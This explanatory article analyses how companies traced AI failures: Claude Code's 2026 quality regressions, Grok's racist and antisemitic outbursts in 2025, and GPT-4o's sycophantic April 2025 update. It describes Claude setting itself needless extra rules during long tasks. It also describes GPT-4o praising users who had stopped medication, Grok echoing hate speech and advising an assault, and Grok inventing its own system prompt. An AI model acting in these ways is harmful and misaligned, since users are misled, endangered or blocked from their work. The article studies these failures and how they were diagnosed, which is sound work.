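| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Potentially all |

The effort setting controls how long Claude reasons before it acts. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. Anthropic made medium the default because its tests had shown that medium gave only slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April Anthropic restored the higher default.

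The caching bug came from an attempt to save users money and time. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of a conversation so that the next request costs less. They discard the copy after a period of inactivity, so they have to process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, that in an extreme case this meant processing more than 900,000 tokens at once, which used up a large part of a subscriber's allowance. Anthropic therefore decided to remove Claude's old reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour.

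The program should have done this once, when the user came back. Because of the bug, it did so on every later turn and kept only the latest block of reasoning. A message sent in the middle of a task could wipe out even the reasoning for that task. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Because text was missing, the stored copy also no longer matched the conversation, so the servers had to process more of it again. Anthropic believes this is why some users complained that their allowances were running out too fast. An investigator who filed billing complaints separately from quality complaints would have missed a clue that they shared a cause.

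Some customers normally worked in idle sessions, which Anthropic called a "corner case". Willison counted 11 such sessions open on one computer and estimated that he did more of his prompting in them than in new ones.

The lower default effort and the caching bug were both live between 26 March and 7 April. Splitting sessions by effort setting and by whether they were fresh or resumed would have separated the two effects. A user who had chosen high effort should have noticed neither problem in a fresh session and only the caching bug in a resumed one. A user on default effort in a fresh session would have noticed only the lower effort.

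Users supplied part of this evidence. On 6 April, according to VibeCodeHQ, Cherny (posting as bcherny) answered an outside audit of Claude Code sessions that had linked the decline to the gradual hiding of Claude's reasoning from users. He said that this change affected only the display, and pointed instead to the medium effort default and to an earlier setting that let the model decide how long to reason. One user replied that the rushed work continued even at high effort, which the medium default could not explain. Complaints like this were the ones worth following, because the user had already ruled out one possible cause. Cherny asked for report numbers so that the team could see whether there was a fault or only normal variation, and another user posted several. Anthropic fixed the caching bug four days later, but has not said whether those reports led to the fix.

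Staff had trouble reproducing the caching bug because of two unrelated experiments. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the versions that customers used. The bug also appeared only when someone returned to a session after leaving it idle for an hour, so a quick test would not trigger it. After staff began looking for the bug, they took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

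The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, though Anthropic did not say how many correct changes Opus 4.7 would also have flagged.

The length limit was an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which it runs a command or edits a file) and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for weeks without seeing a decline. It released the limit on 16 April, the same day as Opus 4.7, so a user who disliked the results could not tell whether the new model or the new instruction had caused them. Outputs from Opus 4.6 in Claude Code could have helped separate the two, because they came from the older model with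 the new instruction. So could outputs from Opus 4.7 through the API, which did not include Claude Code's instructions.

Anthropic found the answer by ablation, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April. A drop on one evaluation out of many could be chance, though the same result on two models makes that less likely. Anthropic published neither the number of evaluations nor their margins of error. Even weak evidence was enough to justify removing the instruction, because removing one instruction has little downside.

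The limit was live for only four days, so it cannot explain the complaints that started the investigation in March. Complaints about conversations between 10 and 16 April are harder to account for, because none of the three changes was live in the current version on those dates. Anthropic had shipped the caching fix in version 2.1.101, but anyone on an older version presumably still had the bug. Splitting the complaints by version would show whether the bug explains them.

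### Why both searches took weeks

Faults that produce error messages are much quicker to find. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) describes another load-balancing problem, in January 2026, which overloaded some servers and caused requests to fail. Its two incidents lasted about two hours in total, compared with a month for the 2025 misrouting. A monitoring program can count failed requests, but the misrouted requests returned fluent answers, so someone had to judge that the answers were poor.

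In both cases the symptoms varied across slices of traffic and from week to week. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes one user in spring 2026 who complained of slowness, another of superficial work, and a third who wondered whether very long contexts were the problem. Together, such reports looked like a general, inconsistent decline. An engineer looking for a single cause would have found none that explained most of them.

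Anthropic's evaluations did not help at first. In 2025, this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could still complete a task after a bad token. Small declines are also hard to measure. In January 2026, after a two-day fault in Claude Code, a co-author of the programming benchmark SWE-bench commented on Hacker News about an outside tracker that seemed to test Claude on 50 tasks once a day. The co-author recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

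The arithmetic supports this. If a model solves about half its tasks, the standard error of a score on 50 tasks is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 7 percentage points

That noise would hide a fall of 3 points. A tester would need about 4,400 attempts with each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. The recommended schedule would take two or three days to produce that many attempts. A tracker that runs once a day produces only two scores during a two-day fault.

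The engineers also had limited access to the conversations in which Claude had made errors, because Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when staff may read them, especially if the user has not submitted them as feedback. Without a transcript, an engineer investigating a complaint cannot see which tokens were wrong or whether the session had been idle. Anthropic credited users in both cases, and in 2026 it singled out those who had sent feedback through the program or posted examples that others could reproduce.

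### Deliberate changes

Many users suspected in both years that Anthropic had made Claude worse on purpose. The company replied in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and said in April 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. It did deliberately trade some quality for speed with the lower effort setting, though it told users about this in the program.

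Two months later Anthropic did restrict a model without telling users. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that for two days after the release of Fable 5 in June 2026, hidden safeguards could alter Claude's answers to some questions about language-model research. Anthropic wanted to stop competitors from using Claude to build rival systems. It withdrew the safeguards on 10 June and acknowledged that hiding them had been a mistake. A general assurance about quality is therefore weak evidence against a deliberate change, and outsiders who match complaints to announced releases may miss changes that were never announced.

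Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage users' work. It attributed other complaints about long machine-learning projects to excessive caution. During a long task, Claude may set itself extra rules and keep following them after they have stopped being useful. The company had seen this in both Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, and in its own work. Dates and session length can help distinguish the two explanations, since the hidden safeguards cannot explain anything after 10 June, and leftover rules should cause more trouble late in a session than early. Until it has a permanent fix, Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to review the rules it has set itself and drop those it no longer needs.

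## Finding the responsible lines of a prompt: Grok in May and July 2025

The Claude faults lasted for weeks and mostly spoiled people's work. Grok's two failures in 2025 lasted only hours, but the bot publicly posted racist propaganda and, in July, advice on attacking a named man. xAI attributed both failures to written instructions, which are easier to inspect than weights or a compiler. But only the May failure was easy to trace, and people still dispute which words caused the July one.

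### The edit of 14 May

People on X tag Grok in a post, often to ask about the post above, and it answers in public. On 14 May 2025, after the unauthorised edit to its prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, many of those answers turned to a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that experts and a South African court have rejected.

One user asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate, and Grok's reply did not mention baseball (quoted in Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Another asked how many times the broadcaster HBO had changed its name. Grok answered, then added a paragraph about South Africa (Fortune, 2025). When users told Grok it was off topic, it apologised and returned to the subject (The Decoder, 2025, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*).

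Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, first documented the pattern that day, and Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed it independently. One reply under a picture of a dog brought up South African farm attacks. As with the stray Thai words in Claude's answers, a few replies this odd were enough to suggest a common cause. Their similarity also hinted at the kind of change behind them. The investor Paul Graham, quoted by UnHerd, compared the replies to the buggy behaviour that follows "a recently applied patch".

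The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on 15 May it said the edit had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", as quoted by VentureBeat. It did not publish the added text or name the person responsible. In February xAI had also blamed an employee's unapproved edit, which told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

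Whoever made the May edit had bypassed xAI's review of prompt changes. IT-Online reported that the company promised to add checks so that no employee could change the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and let outsiders propose changes. According to NZCity, developers nearly accepted a proposal that would have restored a "white genocide" instruction.

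The published prompts became evidence in July, but a prompt is only one way to change a chatbot's answers. In tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder reported that when someone called for xAI to disclose its other controls too, xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied, "Good point."

### Grok's explanations of itself

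While xAI was silent, people asked Grok what had happened. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci shared a reply in which Grok gave what it called the verbatim instruction from its system prompt. The text in Defector directed Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and reflect this in its responses "even if the query is unrelated". That would explain the replies about baseball and dogs. But Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* noted Tufekci's warning that Grok might have made the instruction up.

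A model can copy out its system prompt correctly because the prompt is part of its context, but it can also invent one by the same process of choosing likely next words. By the time people were questioning Grok, the text available to it included users' accusations and news reports. In one conversation, Grok cited these as evidence that someone had tampered with it. There is no evidence that it could see xAI's change log or any record of who had edited the prompt.

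Grok's explanations also varied with the question. When a user asked whether Musk had altered the bot, Grok blamed its training data, "a massive stew of public info", and played down the idea of a conspiracy, according to User Mag. In July Grok first called its use of the name "MechaHitler" satire. It later blamed "an earlier model iteration", although xAI's investigation found that the fault was independent of the model. In a reply quoted by nextpit, it blamed a faulty generalisation from the culture of X and the message board 4chan.

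Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, thought that Grok had made up the wording of the May instruction but had inferred roughly what happened. He suspected that a separate model searched the web and X and wrote a "Post Analysis", which the software then inserted into Grok's context. Grok's replies had mentioned such an analysis several times. If he was right, a user who extracted Grok's system prompt would have found nothing wrong with it. xAI later said that the response bot's prompt had been edited. That statement fits Tufekci's screenshot somewhat better than it fits Fraser's theory, but it does not confirm the wording of the instruction.

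The screenshot would be better evidence if several people had asked neutral questions in fresh conversations, before any version of the prompt was public, and had all received the same text. A prompt the model invented would probably vary from one reply to the next.

The wording of the edit is uncertain, so any inference from it is too. On 15 May Grok said it was sceptical that the Holocaust had killed six million Jews. The Decoder suggested that this might have been a side effect of the edit, because the supposed instruction called for scepticism of mainstream narratives. But *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reported that the ordinary prompt, which xAI published on 16 May, also called Grok "extremely skeptical" and told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority. Grok might therefore have given the same reply without the unauthorised edit.

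xAI's July apology appeared on the same account as Grok's replies, and *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) treats it as an official company statement. Anyone using a post from that account as evidence first has to establish whether a person or the chatbot wrote it.

### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", and on 6 July the company uploaded a rewritten prompt to GitHub. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that runs before the model added the outdated instructions to the bot's prompt. xAI noticed undesired replies the next morning and began to investigate.

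The best-known replies were about a "Cindy Steinberg" account, apparently run by a troll, that had celebrated the deaths of children in Texas floods. Grok wrongly identified a woman in a screenshot as the account's owner and added, "and that surname? Every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When users asked what it meant, Grok answered with stereotypes about Jews. One user then asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler.

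Neo-Nazi accounts joined in, goading Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Saeedy reported that Grok gave people advice on breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer, and assaulting him. Stancil said there were "hundreds and hundreds" of such posts.

At about 3 p.m. Pacific time, the account posted the reply blaming an earlier model iteration. At about 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the update, xAI disabled the bot on X, citing growing abuse. About an hour later, a post on the account announced that xAI was removing the replies and had acted to stop hate speech before Grok posted it. That night xAI deleted a line about political incorrectness from the published prompt. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* reported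 that users could still talk to Grok in its private tab.

Musk first said, on 9 July, that Grok had been too compliant. He later blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. On 12 July xAI published its full explanation and turned the public bot back on.

### How xAI narrowed the cause to three lines

xAI attributed the change in behaviour to deprecated code, meaning code it had stopped using but had not deleted. The update of 7 July triggered this code, which appended eleven instructions to the bot's prompt. Several look harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and making clear when an answer is a guess. The instruction to be extremely sceptical matches, word for word, the line from the May prompt that Saeedy quotes. The eleven were therefore probably part of an older version of the bot's own prompt.

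To find out which of the eleven lines mattered, xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments". An engineer can do this by giving the bot a thread that drew a hateful reply and sampling many answers with all the lines in place. The engineer then removes one line, samples again and compares how often hateful replies recur. xAI did not describe its procedure, but it later simulated the triggering posts and threads to check that its repair worked.

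xAI picked out three lines, all quoted in Engadget:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not fear offending people who are politically correct.
- Grok should understand a post's tone, context and language and "reflect that" in its response.
- Grok should "reply to the post just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post already contained.

xAI said these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values in some circumstances, and to echo the hate speech in a thread. It singled out the instruction on tone because, it said, that line made Grok prioritize earlier posts over responding responsibly or refusing.

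The instruction to match a thread's tone could have left most replies ordinary, since a friendly thread contains nothing hateful to match. Someone who tested the faulty prompt on everyday questions might have noticed only that Grok was chattier. Grok usually has other people's words to imitate. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that 79.8% of requests came inside existing threads, in a sample of 169,137 requests and replies.

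A thread can also get worse as it grows, if the bot treats its own earlier replies as part of the tone to match. Suppose each hateful reply attracts m further requests on average, and each of these has a chance q of getting another hateful reply. One initial hateful reply then leads, on average, to a total of

1 + mq + (mq)² + … = 1 / (1 − mq)

as long as mq is below 1. If q is 30%, an average of two follow-up requests gives a total of 2.5 hateful replies, and an average of three gives 10. With four, mq is above 1, and the expected number keeps growing until people lose interest or the company switches the bot off. These numbers are invented, but they show how publicity could turn a few bad replies in the morning into a flood by the afternoon without any further change to the prompt.

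xAI released neither the ablation data nor a count of harmful replies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much each line contributed, whether one would have been enough, or how many threads xAI tested. Public examples are a poor guide to the harm rate. The median reply in *Asking Grok* received 44 impressions and no likes, so most hateful replies may have gone unnoticed unless someone shared a screenshot.

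### The "politically incorrect" line

Before xAI's explanation appeared, many people blamed the prompt published on 6 July. In it, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. NPR reported that Grok's behaviour appeared to stem from this update. The outburst followed within two days, and xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on the night of 8 July, which looked like an admission that the line was responsible.

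xAI did not include the line among the three it blamed, and its explanation gave no reason for removing it. Others doubted that the line could have had so large an effect alone. Solomon Messing of New York University told Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a likelier cause. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, was confident that adding the line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced anything similar. A similar permission was also still in the prompt of Grok 4, the next model, when The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) examined it on 11 July.

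The 6 July rewrite may still have mattered. Wyatt Walls, whom thezvi quotes, pointed out that it also removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and web search results. A bot that relies more on X posts and also copies their tone could behave much worse than a bot that does only one of the two. The dates fit this explanation, but the evidence is news reports and screenshots, not counts.

| Period in 2025 | Instructions in force | Replies that people reported |
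|---|---|---|
| 16 May to 5 July | Earlier published prompt, including at least one of the eleven lines | Isolated offensive replies |
| 6 July to about 11 p.m. on 7 July | Rewritten prompt | Partisan replies, such as one calling the election of more Democrats "detrimental" |
| About 11 p.m. on 7 July to 3:13 p.m. on 8 July | Rewritten prompt and all eleven old lines | Praise of Hitler, antisemitic memes, advice on attacking Stancil |

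If the old prompt also contained the three operative lines, they had been live for weeks without causing an outburst like that of 8 July, so something else must have made them more dangerous. The rewritten prompt is an obvious candidate. To test this, xAI would have needed to run the old lines with and without the rewrite. If xAI only removed lines from among the eleven lines, the rewrite was present in every test, and xAI did not say what else it varied.

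### Phrases from before the update

Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council pointed out that Grok had already used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*. On 5 July, before the faulty update and before xAI uploaded the rewritten prompt, Grok had also written that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. The user had asked whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films, a question that invited the stereotype.

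The Hollywood reply shows that Grok could repeat antisemitic claims before 7 July, so the old lines cannot have created that ability. They may still have made such replies far more common. Reichlin-Melnick thought the recent prompt changes had turned the bot into "an antisemitism machine". The hundreds of earlier uses of "every damn time" are hard to interpret because the phrase is also an ordinary expression of annoyance. A useful comparison would measure the antisemitic uses as a share of Grok's replies before and after the update. Collections of Grok's public replies are incomplete but might supply some of this data.

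xAI's explanation did not address the earlier phrases. Nor did it address a puzzle in the timing, which a user quoted by thezvi noticed when Grok's answers turned partisan: the published prompts had not changed. xAI may have changed the live prompt before uploading it, or it may have changed something else, such as the sources Grok searched.

### Hateful replies in threads without hate

The historian Angus Johnston argued that Grok was not merely copying the posts around it. He called xAI's and Musk's explanations "easily falsified" because, he said, Grok had initiated one of the most widely shared examples in a thread with no earlier bigoted posts, and had persisted while several users objected. *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot is suddenly posting antisemitic tropes* describes a similar case, in which a user had only asked the bot to identify a woman in an image.

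Johnston's point is strong against Musk's claim that users manipulated Grok, and against tone-matching as the whole explanation, but weaker against xAI's full account. The instruction to be unafraid of giving offence could affect Grok's replies even in threads without hateful posts. xAI also said Grok was susceptible to "existing X user posts", which could include posts retrieved from outside the thread. Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'* reports that Grok had apparently absorbed the antisemitic abuse other users were directing at the "Steinberg" account. Another of the eleven lines told Grok to mention any news or backstory related to a post. This may have led it to bring in the dispute about the floods, though xAI did not name that line as responsible.

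Grok's persistence despite objections is less surprising than its first reply, because its own hateful words were already in the thread by then. Screenshots can't establish what triggered the first reply, because they show the visible posts but not the material the software retrieved, and thezvi notes that people can hide instructions to Grok inside posts. xAI's explanation did not address Johnston's objection, which the company could have answered by publishing the full context behind that reply.

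### The underlying model

Messing and thezvi both suspected training. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reported that Musk had complained in June of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data and planned to retrain Grok on a rewritten body of knowledge. Cooper (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code also began to praise Hitler and urge users to kill themselves. Cooper suggests that an attempt to train Grok to be "anti-woke" could have spread in the same way, strengthening a whole group of antisocial associations. This is possible, but the experiment did not involve Grok and is not evidence that xAI had trained it this way just before 8 July.

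xAI replied that the faulty update was independent of the underlying model and that no other service using its models was affected. This differs from the post on Grok's account on 8 July, which mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved". The best outside support for xAI's later account is the private version of Grok, which users reported was behaving normally. If it ran the same weights as the public bot, the instructions or the retrieved posts must have made the difference. But xAI did not publish a direct comparison, and people could see far fewer private conversations, so they could easily have missed similar failures there.

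Grok 4, however, which xAI released on the night of 9 July, provides some evidence that the weights could produce antisemitic answers without the three lines. The Intercept (2025) reported that Grok 4 replied "Jews" when asked to name, in one word, the group primarily responsible for mass migration to the West. xAI never said that the three lines had reached Grok 4. But the one-word format left Grok no room to reject the question's premise, and a single reply can't show how often it would answer this way.

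The two explanations are compatible. Training may have made Grok unusually prone to producing such text, while the instructions made it produce that text much more often in public threads. The sudden onset suggests that a change on the night of 7 July was the immediate cause, and xAI's explanation fits that timing better than the alternatives do.

The repair does not show which lines were responsible. Once Grok was back, it dismissed users who called for the return of "MechaHitler". But by then xAI had deleted all the appended instructions, rebuilt the surrounding system, changed the prompt and announced measures against hate speech. Any of these could have contributed to the improvement.

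### The meme returns through web search

On 13 July the researcher Riley Goodside asked Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, for its surname, and it answered "Hitler", as Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025) reported. xAI said on 15 July that Grok, which has no surname, had searched the internet for one and found the viral meme about its calling itself "MechaHitler". Without that explanation, the answer could easily have looked like a relapse.

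The earlier failure had created a new trigger context. People had discussed the offensive replies so widely that the discussion now appeared in search results, which the software passed to the model. Deleting the old instructions could not prevent this, and deleting the original replies would not have removed the news stories and jokes about them.

xAI changed the prompt to say that outside sources on Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences "cannot be trusted" and that Grok should avoid searching for them. Willison (2025) noted that the company later added "even when asked". A Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) also tells the model to reject any inappropriate or vulgar earlier Grok replies that it finds in search results.

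In the same statement, xAI addressed a second search problem. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a controversial subject, it often looked up Musk's posts, although nothing in its published prompt told it to. The Decoder reported that asking "Who do you support" in the conflict between Israel and Palestine led to a search for Musk's views, while "Who should one support" produced a fuller answer from a range of sources. xAI concluded that the model, which could identify xAI as its developer, was trying to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis, but noted in a comment in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

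## Tracing harm to a training update: GPT-4o in April 2025

xAI could delete a line from Grok's prompt and run the same thread again to see what changed. A fault in a model's weights is harder to take apart, because training spreads the effect of every adjustment across the whole file, and removing one adjustment means training the model again. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o had a fault of this kind. OpenAI knew within days which release was to blame, but it has never shown publicly which part of the release was responsible.

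### Flattery and dangerous agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. OpenAI prohibits it in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes the relevant rules: the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and a user who asks for criticism should get it.

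Training on people's preferences can work against these rules, because people like being agreed with. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study of 266 misconceptions, in which models trained to predict which answer a person would prefer often chose a well-written answer that confirmed the misconception over an accurate one.

Many of the GPT-4o replies that people shared in April were merely silly. VentureBeat (2025) reported that one user asked in misspelled English what GPT-4o thought their IQ was, and it estimated 130 to 145. Another proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a novelty gift, and GPT-4o called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. When a user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley at the expense of several animals, it praised them for knowing what mattered to them.

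Other replies could have hurt someone. A user wrote that they had stopped their medication and left their family, who they believed were sending radio signals through the walls. GPT-4o answered "good for you" and said it was proud of them. It gave a similar answer to a user who had given up medication for a "spiritual awakening journey", according to CNN (2025). It told a user who felt like a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* describes a screenshot in which it praised a user for getting angry at someone who had asked for directions.

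These examples show what GPT-4o could write, but they are weak evidence that it harmed anyone. The message about radio signals was a test by an account that often criticises AI. OpenAI declined to comment when the BBC asked about the other medication case. When an editor at The Verge entered the radio-signal message, GPT-4o gave a more measured reply. The difference could be due to chance, stored memories, or a change OpenAI had made in the meantime. Sending the message a few hundred times to the old and new versions would have shown how much the update raised the risk, but no one appears to have published such a test while both versions were available.

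The two kinds of reply also call for different measurements. A tester could find the flattery with almost any question about the user's own ideas. To find the dangerous replies, the tester had to write like someone in trouble who was presenting the trouble as good news.

### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout reaches all users |
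| 26 and 27 April | OpenAI monitors usage and feedback while complaints spread |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first statement |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a longer explanation |

Users had little information to trace the problem themselves. The Decoder (2025) reported that the update came without a detailed list of changes. OpenAI said only that it had changed when GPT-4o saves memories, improved its science and mathematics, and made it guide conversations more actively. It did not mention a new reward in training. OpenAI later admitted that its release notes had said too little, and explained that it had expected the update to be fairly subtle.

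The first public explanation was the system prompt. On 28 April Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found a fix. Willison (2025) obtained the prompts from before and after the fix. The old one told GPT-4o to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery.

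OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line did not cause the flattery, and other observers said the line had been in the prompt since long before the flattery began. The line had seemed to be a complete explanation, and a similar instruction about tone did contribute to Grok's failure two months later. The new prompt was a stopgap during the rollback. An instruction not to flatter can reduce flattery whatever its cause, so the improvement on Sunday night was almost no evidence of what had caused it.

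The line may still have contributed. Even if it had little effect with the old weights, it could have had a stronger effect with the new ones, which made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI could have tested this by running the new weights with the line removed and nothing added, but it has not reported doing so.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

On 29 April OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it said the update had combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. One of them was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had until then limited sycophancy.

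An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look safe individually can do this. Suppose the original reward scores an honest reply to a bad idea 0.3 higher than a flattering one. One change adds 0.2 to the flattering reply's score, and another change, made for a different reason, also adds 0.2. Either change alone leaves the honest reply 0.1 ahead, but together they put the flattering reply 0.1 ahead, and training starts to make flattery more likely. A team that tested the changes one at a time would approve both. The real interaction may have been less simple, since memory and fresher data are not rewards and would affect the model in other ways.

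The ratings were plausibly part of the problem. A thumbs-down often means that a reply was wrong, so the signal is useful for most questions. But a person who believes that their family is sending radio signals will probably give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees. The signal is therefore least reliable in the conversations where agreement does the most harm. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that belief-distorting conversations with Claude received high ratings. Stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, perhaps by giving the model more of what the user already believed.

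OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, give a more definite explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that teams met in an improvised war room on the Monday, examined the components of the update and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Both accounts point to user feedback, but the reporters don't mention an interaction with the other changes.

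OpenAI could settle this with an experiment. Each of the three changes can be included or left out, which gives 2³ = 8 possible versions. OpenAI could train all eight, give them the same messages and compare how sycophantic the replies are. If the version with only the ratings reward were as sycophantic as the full update, that reward would be enough to explain the problem. If it were only slightly more sycophantic than the old model, the combination of changes would matter. Eight training runs would be expensive, but OpenAI may have had some of the versions already. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many candidates for the April update, with slightly different recipes.

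OpenAI has published no such comparison. Its diagnosis therefore rests on knowledge of what went into the update, a plausible mechanism and the judgement of the people who trained the model. OpenAI later published much more direct evidence that training caused ChatGPT's harmless goblin habit.

### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI had four kinds of check before a release, and the update got through all of them. The offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of these evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

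The safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Someone who announces that they have stopped their medication is not malicious and has not asked for anything forbidden. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but those tests would presumably have missed a cheerful user who asked only for approval.

The update did well in the A/B test. Employees called the winning candidate "HH", and four of them told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it each day. By then, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

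HH's success in this test was much weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on a reward derived from such ratings, so it would naturally get good ratings in the test. A larger test of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The test was also small, so it would have included few people in crisis.

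The remaining check was by expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Accounts of what they said differ. OpenAI wrote that some testers found the model slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes this to the testers' instructions, which told them to look at tone and style and did not mention sycophancy.

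Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's staff had correctly identified the fault before the release. OpenAI's wording suggests a vaguer unease, though both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing.

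OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Managers often have good reason to prefer the measured responses of many users to the impressions of a few colleagues, but in this case the colleagues were the only people whose job was to judge the quality that the user data did not measure, and a delay would have done little harm. OpenAI afterwards changed its rules so that concerns about behaviour could block a release.

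Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, called sycophancy the inevitable result of using A/B tests to shape a model's personality, and said the same thing was happening in Microsoft's Copilot. "Inevitable" is probably too strong, since a company can measure sycophancy and penalise it, as OpenAI later did. But his argument explains why the problem could return even after OpenAI withdrew HH.

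### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI went back to a version it had released in late March, which staff called "GG" and the company described as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said so on 27 April, writing that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

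OpenAI's diagnosis therefore explains why HH was worse than GG, but not why GG was sycophantic. If OpenAI first used the new ratings reward in the April update, that reward cannot have made GG sycophantic. The company's first statement mentions ratings as a normal part of how it trains models, so an earlier and weaker use of them may have had some effect on GG.

Signs of trouble appeared before HH existed. In March, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his staff to look into it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said the emails had alerted them to behaviour they had not seen before.

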